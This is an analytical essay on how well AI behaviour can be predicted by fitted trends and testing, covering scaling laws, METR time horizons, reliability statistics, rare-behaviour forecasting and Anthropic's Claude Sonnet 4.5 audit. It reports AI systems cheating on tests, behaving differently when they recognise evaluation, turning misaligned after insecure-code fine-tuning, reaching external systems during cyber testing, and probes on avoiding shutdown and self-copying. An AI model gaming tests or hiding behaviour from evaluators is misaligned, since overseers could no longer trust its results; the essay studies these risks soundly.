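Anthropic had reached a related conclusion from an earlier experiment, announced in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). It found that automated research was already practical where outcomes could be graded, and that the bottleneck was moving from proposing and running ideas to designing evaluations. That is a success for the experimental view, but the evaluations still have to be designed. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to bother writing one. To write a benchmark for a failure that nobody has seen, someone has to describe what it would look like and what conditions would cause it. A rough theory can provide such a description. So can watching systems closely in use, as people did with GPT-4o's flattery, but that only works for failures whose first occurrence would do tolerable harm.

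## How well do fitted trends predict new AI systems?

Developers already spend large sums based on forecasts that involve very little theory. Before training a large language model, they train a series of smaller ones, fit a curve to the results and extend it to the model they want to build. Some of these forecasts are public and have since come true or failed, so there is now some evidence of how well prediction works without explanation.

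### The standard scaling law

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data or computing power. The error is usually the *loss*, which is low when a model gives a high probability to the text that actually comes next. If a model gave every correct token (a word or part of a word) a probability of 10 per cent, its loss would be 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. At 20 per cent it would be 1.6.

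The most widely used form comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), which introduced a model called Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Researchers train models with many combinations of N and D, measure each model's final loss L, and choose the five remaining numbers so that the curve fits these losses.

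E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, because nobody can be certain which word comes next in ordinary text. A/N^α is the extra loss from having only N parameters, even with perfect training. B/D^β is the extra loss from stopping after a limited number of training steps on a limited sample of text. If α were 0.3, multiplying N by ten would halve A/N^α and leave B/D^β unchanged. So a developer has to increase both N and D to keep reducing the loss.

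This formula contains a little theory, since each term stands for a recognisable source of error. But the exponents α and β are fitted to data, and researchers are still trying to derive them from theory, so the formula is closer to a general empirical law than to a causal mechanism.

The law was useful almost immediately because it implied that Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, was far too large for the computing power used to train it. Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, was trained with the same amount of computation on much more text. It scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a broad exam, compared with Gopher's 60.0. A panel of 73 competitive forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to reach only 63.4 per cent by June 2023, more than a year after Chinchilla's result.

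However, an earlier scaling law, from 2020, implied that developers with 100 times the computing power should use about 29 times as many parameters and 3.5 times as much data, whereas the Chinchilla law implies roughly ten times as much of each. Later researchers traced the disagreement to details such as how to count parameters and tune small models. In the meantime, developers who followed the 2020 law trained several large models on too little text.

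### The forecast for GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known forecast of this kind. OpenAI used a simpler law, L(C) = aC^b + c, whose only input is the amount of computation, C. Here b is negative and c is the loss that no amount of computation removes. OpenAI fitted the law to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and made the forecast shortly after the main training run began, without using any partial results. It reports that the forecast was highly accurate, but supports this with a graph and gives no error figure.

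OpenAI also forecast a skill: how often GPT-4 would write a correct program for the short coding problems in a set called HumanEval. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were very accurate for one group and almost as good for four others, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group. The method worked only for problems that each of the smaller models could solve at least once in many attempts, so OpenAI was forecasting how often GPT-4 would do something that weaker models already did occasionally.

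A fitted trend would have given the wrong prediction in the report's third example, a task called Hindsight Neglect. In this task, a model reads about a bet and how it turned out, and must judge whether the bet was worth taking. A bet with a 90 per cent chance of losing $100 and a 10 per cent chance of winning $200 is a bad decision even for someone who happens to win, because it loses $70 on average. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the worked examples shown to the model first are misleading. In all of them the good bets won and the bad bets lost, so a model can learn to judge a bet by its result. Small models scored around chance, and larger ones fell below it at around 10²² training operations, so a fitted trend would have predicted an even lower score for GPT-4. Instead, GPT-4 reversed the trend, and OpenAI gave this as an example of a capability that remains hard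 to predict.

The reversal was welcome, but on another task performance could just as well have turned for the worse. Nothing in the small models' scores showed where the curve would turn. Someone who understood the task might have guessed that a sufficiently able model would work out the expected value instead of copying the pattern, but this is easy to say in hindsight, and it would have been much harder to predict the model size at which it would happen.

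### Loss forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Loss forecasts have since become more open and, in some cases, very accurate. Marin, an open project that trains language models in public, registered a forecast in advance for a run with 25 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description of a smaller model in the same series, the final loss was within 0.2 per cent of the forecast, which had used 300 times less computation than the run. Registering forecasts in advance makes it harder for a developer to look accurate by announcing only the ones that came true. The project later registered a forecast loss of 2.252 for a model of a different design, which uses only 16 billion of its 129 billion parameters for any one token. Liang (2026), in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, reports that the loss was lower than forecast,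 which is a better result for the developer but still a forecasting error.

The method also works outside language. *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted the law to models of particle-physics data, then trained five more with up to 113 times as much computation as any model in the fit. The average error was 0.26 per cent and the largest was 0.66 per cent. *InfoLaw* (2026) predicted the effect of mixing text of different quality and repeating some of it. On mixtures and model sizes not used in the fit, its average error was 0.15 per cent and its largest was 0.96 per cent.

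These results are impressive by the standards of almost any science that forecasts complicated systems. But the loss is predictable partly because developers work hard to keep everything except scale the same. OpenAI wrote that a large part of the GPT-4 project was building methods that behave predictably across scales, and its models all used the same methodology. Marin likewise trains every model in its series from one recipe.

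In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) show that a trend's accuracy can depend on how thoroughly researchers tune hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate. They trained language models with 4 to 34 million parameters. When they used the best of four hyperparameter combinations at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 combinations the law was clear but forecast poorly, and they needed 256 for it to forecast accurately. Small models are especially sensitive to these settings. At 4 million parameters, 7.9 per cent of combinations came close to the best possible loss, compared with 28.1 per cent at 134 million. Even with extensive tuning, they advise against relying too much on the forecast number, because extrapolation compounds small errors. They prefer to use small models for qualitative questions, such as which of two designs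 will work better as models grow.

In *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System*, Li and Maddison (2026) fitted the standard scaling law to the original Chinchilla data. When fitted to all of the data, the law described even the largest runs well. That good fit gave little warning of how the law would perform when they fitted it only to runs that used less computation, leaving a fiftyfold gap in computation before the runs to be predicted. Its forecasts became noticeably worse, and they worsened further as the gap grew.

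Li and Maddison's own formula did better, and it is more like a theory. It treats training as a series of noisy steps towards the bottom of a bowl, and calculates the loss remaining after a given number of steps. Unlike the standard law, it includes a term for the noise from updating the model on a small batch of text at a time. The formula could therefore predict the effect of changing the batch size, and it forecast losses at up to 1,000 times the computation in the data it was fitted to. So a rough picture of the mechanism seems to help even in curve fitting. But they tested the formula only on models of up to 2 billion parameters, and Efron's warning about inventors comparing their own methods with the old standard applies to them too.

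### Equally good fits that disagree

Even when a registered forecast proves right, the data behind it may have fitted other curves equally well. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the five-number law to four published series of models by the usual method, which starts a search from many points and keeps the best result. They then looked for other choices of the five numbers that fitted the data at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest run. The predicted computation needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146 between the most optimistic and most pessimistic curves. They connect this with the Rashomon effect, which Breiman described in 2001.

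Some of that disagreement is avoidable, because the usual search missed the best fit by between 2 and 180 per cent across the four series. But in an artificial example, two curves that were both guaranteed to be within 1 per cent of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75. These figures come from the extremes of each range, so they don't show that a typical forecast is this far out.

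The factors are large partly because loss falls so slowly as computation increases. If the loss above the floor E shrinks in proportion to C^−0.15, where C is computation and the exponent is chosen for illustration, an error of 10 per cent in that part of the loss corresponds to nearly a factor of two in computation. A forecast can therefore be close on loss but far off on the computation needed to reach a given loss. That may matter for safety planning, because developers often want to know when models will reach a level of performance rather than how low the loss will be on a given date.

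The margins of error that researchers report can also understate the uncertainty in a fitted trend. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) tried to replicate the original five-number fit and found that the published curve did not match its own data. The published margins of error were so narrow that justifying them would have taken over 600,000 experiments, but the original team had probably run fewer than 500. The team had stopped its search for the best-fitting curve too early and rounded the published numbers too much. The corrected fit agreed with the team's other two methods, so its advice about model size still held. But the errors went uncorrected for two years in one of the most influential papers in the field.

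### From loss to behaviour

People who deploy a model care about how it behaves, so a forecast of its loss is useful to them only if loss reliably predicts behaviour.

Lourie and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that models with the same loss have the same abilities if they were trained on the same data, even if they differ in size or design. People can use this finding to predict which models will have the same abilities, but they may still have to test one of those models to find out what the abilities are.

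To find out how often the step from loss to ability follows a simple curve, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. The usual formula is

y = a·exp(c·x) + b,

where y is the score on the task and x the model's loss on a chosen sample of text. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39 per cent, improved smoothly and predictably in this way. On the rest, the score fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or was too noisy to use.

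They also found that ordinary changes to an experiment could change the result. On one set of reading-comprehension questions, changing the text used to measure loss reversed which of two training datasets looked better. Scores on one common-sense test rose and fell in one laboratory's experiments but followed a clean curve in another's, possibly because the second laboratory used a different number of answer choices.

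I would not treat 39 per cent as a general success rate, because other tasks or larger models could give a very different figure. For example, one project's models showed no trend on a set of yes-or-no questions, but only because their losses covered too narrow a range. Models with a wider range of losses did show a trend. The analysis also draws on only two earlier projects, and its authors acknowledge that better techniques may overcome the problem.

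*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports a more hopeful result. Its predictions of benchmark accuracy, made directly from the amount of computation used in training, were off by less than 3 percentage points on average for models trained with up to 6.7 times more computation than those in the fit. But the fit used only runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, so it could not have forecast an ability that had not yet appeared. The increase in scale was also small compared with the 300-fold and 10,000-fold increases in the loss forecasts.

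Part of the difficulty comes from how tests are scored. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the unpredictability of multiple-choice scores to the probabilities that a model assigns to the wrong answers. For example, a model that assigns 30 per cent to the right answer and 25, 25 and 20 per cent to three wrong ones gets the question right. If a larger model assigns 35 per cent to the right answer but 40 per cent to one of the wrong ones, it gets the question wrong, even though it gives the right answer a higher probability than the smaller model did. A forecast of the score therefore has to predict the probabilities of all four answers.

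Marin forecasts scores in two steps. It first forecasts a smooth quantity, such as the probability of the right answer, and then converts this into a score with an S-shaped curve fitted to other people's models. This is sensible, and it lets small models provide useful information while their scores are still near chance. But it requires somebody to know the question and the right answer in advance, and it requires other models that have already shown the ability. The curve therefore couldn't be fitted for a kind of misbehaviour that no model has yet shown.

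### Emergent misalignment

Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found a behaviour that no existing fitted trend covered. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 coding examples. In each one, a user asked for help with a program and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about ethics, politics or AI's place in the world.

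The team then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans and advice that could get a user hurt. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions that the team had chosen in advance, the rate was about 6 per cent, which is probably a better estimate of how common the effect was.

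Before publishing, the team asked other researchers to rate how surprising they would find various possible results, with the real ones mixed in. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising. This counts somewhat against both sides of the debate, because neither a fitted trend nor a theory of how language models learn had predicted the effect.

The team also trained another copy on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user asked for flawed code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. That copy showed almost no misalignment. So the flawed code alone was not enough to produce the effect. What the examples implied about the assistant's intentions also seems to have mattered, and an explanation would have to account for that. A developer who tracked only the quality of the code would have had no reason to expect the two models to answer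 questions about humanity differently.

The episode also shows a limit that more accurate loss forecasts would not remove, because those forecasts concern only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Here a few thousand examples, added after that stage, changed how the model behaved on unrelated subjects. OpenAI found that later training hardly affected GPT-4's exam results, but developers use later training to change how a model behaves towards people.

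### One trend, three forecasts

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, tracks a measure that is closer to real work than loss is. This measure, the *50 per cent time horizon*, is the length of task that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing, where length is the time a skilled person takes. A model with a one-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, and its success rate falls as tasks get longer.

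METR (2026), in *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a model that Anthropic released in November 2025, at 320 minutes. It also fitted doubling times of 196.5, 130.8 or 88.6 days, depending on whether the fit began in 2019, 2023 or 2024. Someone who wants to extend the trend can use

future horizon = present horizon × 2^(days ahead ÷ doubling time).

Over 365 days, the horizon grows by a factor of 3.6 at the slowest rate (1.86 doublings) and 17 at the fastest (4.12 doublings).

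| Start of fit | Doubling time | Horizon one year after November 2025 | Check: horizon in November 2025, projected from 60 minutes in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 19 hours | 157 minutes |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 37 hours | 255 minutes |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 93 hours | 508 minutes |

The three forecasts range from two or three working days to more than two working weeks. All come from the same measurements, and the choice between them depends on whether progress really sped up around 2024 and whether it will stay that fast. The measurements alone aren't enough to settle that. One would also need some view of what is driving the trend, such as spending on computation or new training methods, and how long it can continue.

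The last column projects forward from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a horizon of 60 minutes when Anthropic released it in February 2025. The actual horizon nine months later was 320 minutes, so the middle rate came closest, and the rate based on the longest record was too low by half. This test favors the fits, because all three already included the later result.

METR also corrected its modelling in March 2026, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20 per cent. If the starting point fell by the full 20 per cent and the doubling times stayed the same, the three forecasts would become roughly 15, 30 and 74 hours, so the correction matters much less than the choice of start date. Cheating, where a model exploits a flaw in the test instead of doing the task, is a more awkward problem. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the horizon was shorter if cheating runs counted as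 failures than if they counted as successes. Neither choice is obviously right for forecasting ability. The cheating may be the most important thing in the data for safety, but it affects the horizon only through how those runs are scored.

It may be impossible to tell which forecast was right. METR said in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and all three original forecasts exceed that. A fitted trend can extend beyond the range anyone can check, even when the models are available to test.

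### Averages, particular behaviours and safety

Smooth averages over very many cases have extrapolated well when developers hold the measurement conditions steady. Loss is the clearest example, since it averages over billions of tokens. Average success on familiar tasks has extrapolated reasonably well over shorter ranges. METR's time horizon is also an average and has grown fairly regularly, but nobody has shown that a single growth rate can be relied on for long. Particular behaviours have been much harder to predict. Scores have reversed or jumped, and one of the most striking changes in behaviour came from a kind of training that nobody had thought to track.

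An average can stay regular while the individual cases behind it change in different directions. A doctor can't use a country's steady death rate, for example, to predict which patients will die. Even researchers who are optimistic about theory tend to aim for averages. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, expect a theory that describes coarse overall statistics and accurately predicts the average case, rather than one that gives strict guarantees for the worst case. They hope it will provide firmer foundations for safety work, but such a theory might not predict a particular dangerous behaviour any better than a fitted curve does. Nguyen thinks the regularities known so far usually apply only within closely related settings.

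There seems to be no public case of someone registering a forecast of a trend in a safety property, such as how often a model deceives its users, before training a much larger model and then confirming the forecast, as Marin did for loss. Chen and colleagues checked that the gains from their training methods persisted in larger models but did not forecast the size of those gains. Forecasts of rare failures from test samples come closer, but they cover how one system will behave over many more uses, not how its successor will behave.

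Hardly anybody has publicly tried to forecast safety properties, so the lack of a confirmed forecast doesn't prove that they are unpredictable. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that it planned to register forecasts of various capabilities before large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field. A developer could do the same for deception or sycophancy by measuring its rate in a series of small models given the same post-training, then publishing the expected rate for the next model. Several correct forecasts would be evidence for the empirical view, at least for failures that already appear in small models and can be counted in tests.

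## How much safety can testing alone establish?

A developer cannot fit a trend to a failure that has never happened. But if it tests a system many times and finds no failures, it can work out how often the system might still fail in use. The testing needed grows very quickly as failures become less tolerable.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and a developer runs n tests. If the tests are independent of one another and representative of real use, the chance of seeing no failures at all is

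(1 − p)ⁿ.

A high failure rate makes a clean result unlikely. The developer can therefore rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, every rate that would have given a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest remaining rate satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and since ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small,

p ≈ 3/n.

The statistical rule of three implies that after 3,000 tests without a failure, a developer can be 95 per cent confident that the system fails less than about once in a thousand uses. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes about three million clean tests. If people then use the system a billion times, the bound still allows a thousand failures. The true number may be much lower, even zero, but the tests can't show that.

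If a failure must never happen, the developer might want 95 per cent confidence that the chance of even one such failure in all future use is below 5 per cent. By the same arithmetic, the developer would have to run about 58 times as many tests as there will ever be uses, with no failures.

### What aircraft software taught engineers

Engineers met this problem when software began to control aircraft. A commonly quoted requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) did not think this requirement unreasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

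In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to show that software has only a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such software would fail about once every ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would have to wait about 114 years before they could expect to see one failure.

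Fitting a trend does not solve this problem. A program's failure rate often falls fairly regularly as programmers fix bugs, and a *reliability growth model* extends that trend into the future. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli re-analysed, a program failed on 98 per cent of inputs after its first fix and on only 0.08 per cent after its sixth. On the fitted line, it would reach the required failure rate after 23 fixes, but the last of those bugs would cause failures so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same diminishing returns in a command and control system, where testing had to last 22 times the average time to the next failure at an early stage and 70 times that average later on.

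Redundancy can support a much lower estimated failure rate than testing a single system, but only if failures are independent. Suppose three teams write the same program separately, and the system follows the majority. If each version fails independently once in a million runs, at least two will fail together only about three times in a trillion. When researchers ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Butler and Finelli showed that testers could easily miss such failures in a more reliable system. If the versions failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would have only about a one in twelve chance of revealing it. AI developers rely on a similar assumption if they multiply a model's failure rate by its monitor's, since two models with similar training may have the same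 blind spots.

### What a clean record is worth

Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what someone should believe after a clean test. If the tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate and the software then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it survives another t hours is

t₀/(t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. So a thousand hours of testing without a failure justify 50% confidence that the next thousand will also be free of failures, and the same confidence about a billion hours requires a billion hours of testing without a failure.

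A tester who wants to be more confident than this must start out more confident. Littlewood and Strigini describe the starting opinion with two numbers, a and b, which change the formula to ((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))ᵃ. If a is 1, the median time to failure is b + t₀. So someone who wants a median of a million hours but will test for only a thousand needs b to be 999,000, which means believing before the test begins that the median is 999,000 hours. The test then contributes only 0.1% of the final figure.

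A good track record justifies only limited confidence that the next product will be safe. If all n earlier products of a development process were safe enough, and nobody had a prior opinion about the process, the chance that the next one will also be safe enough is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After nine safe releases, there is still a one in eleven chance that the tenth will not be safe enough. The formula applies only if the new product resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure similarity for software. An AI company releasing a model with new abilities has the same problem.

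Littlewood and Strigini noted that in other kinds of engineering, some of the confidence that testing can't provide comes from a well-understood theory of how designs behave. Explanatory theory can therefore justify a strong belief before the tests begin, but only if there is good evidence for the theory. They were just as sceptical of strong claims for particular ways of developing software, because there was rarely much evidence for those claims.

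Fixing a fault in software can introduce a new one, and running the software for a long time again seems to be the only way to become confident that it hasn't. The same probably applies to retraining a language model, as the insecure-code experiment with GPT-4o suggests, so a developer can't simply add the tests the model passed before an update to those it passed afterward.

Computing has become much cheaper since 1993. Looking back at the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accepted that engineers could now simulate very long tests. They thought this made other doubts more important, such as whether the test equipment and the procedure for judging answers could be trusted. In AI testing, the judge is often another language model. If it misses half of all failures at random, the rule of three gives a bound of 6/n instead of 3/n. If it always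 misses a certain kind of failure, no number of tests will give any bound for that kind.

They also objected to people citing their paper for a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system, the evidence and how much people know about systems of that type. For example, it is practical to ask a chatbot three million short questions, but not to reproduce a week's work at a bank faithfully three million times. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

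Engineers can also design a system so that its software needn't be so reliable. Guidelines for British nuclear power did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and Littlewood and Strigini connect this limit with the practice of adding separate safety mechanisms. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* recommends designing systems so that a reliability analysis has to include only a few interacting components. AI developers can similarly limit what a system has access to. If the worst possible failure is tolerable once in a thousand uses, 3,000 representative tests without a failure are enough, and no explanatory theory is needed. The empirical view is strongest in this case, but the case applies to fewer systems as developers give them more freedom.

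### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

The rule of three counts each test only as a pass or a failure, so it treats two refused harmful requests the same even if one came much closer to succeeding. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that uses this difference and is probably the best empirical answer to the arithmetic above.

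A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a request that it usually refuses may occasionally work. For each test query, Jones and colleagues measure the *elicitation probability*, p, which is the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour in response to that query. They then turn each p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which is higher for more dangerous queries. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, gives them reason to expect the highest scores to fall on a straight line. If ψ(n) is the score that only one query in n exceeds, then

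ln(1/n) = a·ψ(n) + b.

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, extend the line to a larger n, and convert the predicted score back into a probability. The result is again a fitted trend, this time across queries rather than models.

The line implies that each time n grows tenfold, the logarithm of the elicitation probability shrinks by a constant factor. An invented example uses a factor of two-thirds and, for simplicity, fits the line to two measured points rather than ten.

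| How rare the query is | Chance that it works each time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A developer might send a thousand such queries and see no harmful answers. From the forecast, the developer would learn that a million queries probably include one that produces a harmful answer about once in every 15 attempts.

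Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 queries for each substance, made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 of them, and compared these with the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time. Underestimates, which are the worse mistake for safety, occurred 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries rather than just the most dangerous ones.

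The average error was less impressive, at a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent, the remaining 28 per cent must have missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. However, the average absolute error was below 0.02, so in most of these misses the predicted and actual probabilities must both have been tiny.

In most of these experiments, Jones and colleagues measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because this takes little compute. In a more realistic check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled whole answers and looked for a telltale word. In 75 per cent of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time. The team also tested a model under 100,000 sets of developer instructions, using multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere.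 The average error for the worst instructions was 0.05, or 0.14 where no instructions in the small test had made the bad answer the more likely one. The team acknowledges that a model's choice between two written options may not match what it would do with real tools.

This is a success for prediction without explanation, since the method forecasts failures without requiring anyone to know why some queries are more dangerous than others. But it only works for behaviour that the tester can describe well enough to recognise. The simulated deployments were also at most about a thousand times larger than the tests, whereas real models receive billions of queries. Jones and colleagues expect the trend to continue because a billion is not much further on a logarithmic scale. Butler and Finelli were warier of this kind of extrapolation, because they saw little reason to believe that a reliability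 model that is accurate at moderate levels stays accurate at very high ones, where nobody can check it.

### Two assumptions behind the numbers

All of these estimates assume that tests resemble actual use. Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same distribution and did not study what happens when the two differ. They hope that past queries are often representative of future ones, but they note that attackers adapt to a model and users find new uses for it as it becomes more capable. They also suggest continuing to measure after release, which would make a shift easier to notice but is adequate only if the first failures are tolerable.

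The estimates also assume that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Car makers can assume this because a car can't recognise a crash test. A language model might be able to tell that it is being tested, an ability called *evaluation awareness*, and this may change how it acts. This is a kind of distribution shift, since the model must be responding to some difference between tests and real use. It is unusually hard to eliminate because a capable model may detect differences that its testers have overlooked.

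More realistic tests are the obvious remedy, but they can be dangerous. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI tightened its controls on network access and permissions in August 2026 after an unreleased model reached external systems during internal cyber testing. It also paused its largest planned training run of this kind while it strengthened its safeguards.

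### The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did very well on the company's alignment tests. One set of tests put models in fictional companies where they could blackmail an executive, sabotage a competing AI's research or frame a user for a crime to advance their own goals. Anthropic's earlier models had often crossed ethical lines in these settings. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports that the new model took deceptive actions only twice in about 52,000 prompts, both times with extended thinking, the model's written reasoning before it answers, turned off. It took none in the roughly 26,000 prompts with extended thinking turned on, so the rule of three would put the rate there below about one in 8,700.

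However, the model often remarked that it was being tested. It objected to a scenario or called it suspicious in about 13 per cent of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated auditor. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that the model mentioned being evaluated in 16.6 per cent of the institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models for deception, found no strategic deception on tasks where other models had rates of up to 12 per cent. But the model sometimes behaved more honestly when its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and Apollo could not rule out that this partly explained the result.

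Setting aside the runs in which the model mentioned a test could have missed runs in which it recognised one without mentioning it, so Anthropic examined the model's internal activity. It used a tool that breaks this activity into *features*, each of which tends to respond to one kind of content. During the later stages of training, features for fake, suspicious or fictional content had become much more active on the misalignment tests. Researchers then used *activation steering*, which changes chosen patterns of internal activity while the model runs, to suppress the patterns associated with recognising a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model then mentioned tests much less often and that, in some cases, its misaligned behaviour increased.

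So the good test results depended partly, but not entirely, on the model treating the tests as artificial. Even when Anthropic suppressed the model's recognition of tests as strongly as it tried, Sonnet 4.5 was no more misaligned than the company's earlier models, and in most versions of the experiment it was less misaligned. The most common failure under suppression was going along with harmful instructions. Anthropic found no sign that the model was trying to fool its testers, and suspects that recognising a test simply makes the model's ethical principles more salient.

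That failure also has a less worrying possible explanation. The patterns that mark a blackmail scenario as fake may also help the model spot fraudulent requests in ordinary use. Suppressing them could make the model more gullible than it would ever be in deployment, and the experiment would then overstate the danger. Steering shows that the patterns affect behaviour, but we need some account of what they represent to tell what this implies about how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test.

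Other evidence also suggests that the improvement was not just an effect of testing. Anthropic found no significant disagreement on most measures between its evaluations and small trials of the model in real work. In *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, argues that the model also improved on the tests that were indistinguishable from situations it could meet in deployment. This argument is strong for everyday behaviour but weaker for rare and extreme situations, which are the hardest to stage convincingly.

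Claude Haiku 4.5, the next model, recognised these scenarios so often that Anthropic did not publish its full results. According to a passage from the model's system card quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the suite consisted of many similar variants of only three core scenarios. The 26,000 clean prompts for Sonnet 4.5 were therefore far from independent. In the extreme case, where all variants of a scenario pass or fail together, they would amount to three tests, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 63 per cent instead of one in 8,700. The correct bound is presumably somewhere in between, but it can't be calculated from the number of prompts alone.

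### What a safety case adds

A developer that wants to release a model has to base its decision on this sort of mixed evidence. One way to do this is to write a *safety case*, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A test report may simply list results, but in a safety case the developer has to explain what each result is supposed to establish and under which assumptions.

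Anthropic's system card contains much of the material for a formal safety case, though it is not one. Setting out its main claims as a safety case shows which of them rest on tests alone.

| Claim about Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Main support | What the claim rests on |
|---|---|---|
| It rarely deceives or sabotages for its own ends | Two deceptive actions in about 52,000 staged prompts | Tests |
| It behaves in use much as it does in tests | Few differences between evaluations and small trials in real work | Observed use |
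| Recognising tests does not account for all of its improvement | No more misaligned than earlier models when researchers suppressed the relevant patterns | Tests, plus an account of what the patterns do |
| It could not save a harmful act for after release | Unreliable at acting only outside tests, even on instruction | Tests of ability, plus an argument about what hiding would require |

The last claim addresses failures too rare for ordinary sampling to detect reliably. A model that inserted a security flaw into one program in a million would probably pass every test before release and still insert many flaws afterwards. Anthropic therefore tested whether models could follow such a strategy. It told each model how many times it would run and that 10 per cent of those runs were tests, then asked it to produce a certain word at least once outside the tests and never within them. None succeeded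 in a simulated deployment of more than 1,000 runs.

That is reassuring only because these models are bad at acting at random. A simple program with a random number generator would succeed about 70 per cent of the time if it produced the word two or three times on average. The claim depends on a weakness that a later model may not have, so a developer would have to test it again for each release.

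Littlewood and Strigini described a way to include doubts about assumptions in the calculation of risk. Suppose that clean tests support a one in a million chance of a serious failure during a deployment, provided that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Suppose also that there is a 1 per cent chance that it behaves differently in use, and that the developer cautiously assumes a serious failure in that case. The overall risk is then 1.0001 per cent. Running ten times as many clean tests would reduce it only to 1.00001 per cent.

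At that point, the developer would do better to investigate the assumption than to run more tests. Wider trials might help, and so might an account of how the model recognises tests. Anthropic's steering experiment combined a test with the beginnings of such an account. But an explanation can also be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about mathematical proofs of software, which apply to a formal description of a program rather than to the program running in the world. Among the features that changed during training, Anthropic found none for deception or secrecy, but it called these experiments "far from airtight". A safety case that relied on them would need its own estimate of the chance that the tool had missed something, and developers could not get that estimate by testing more clean prompts.

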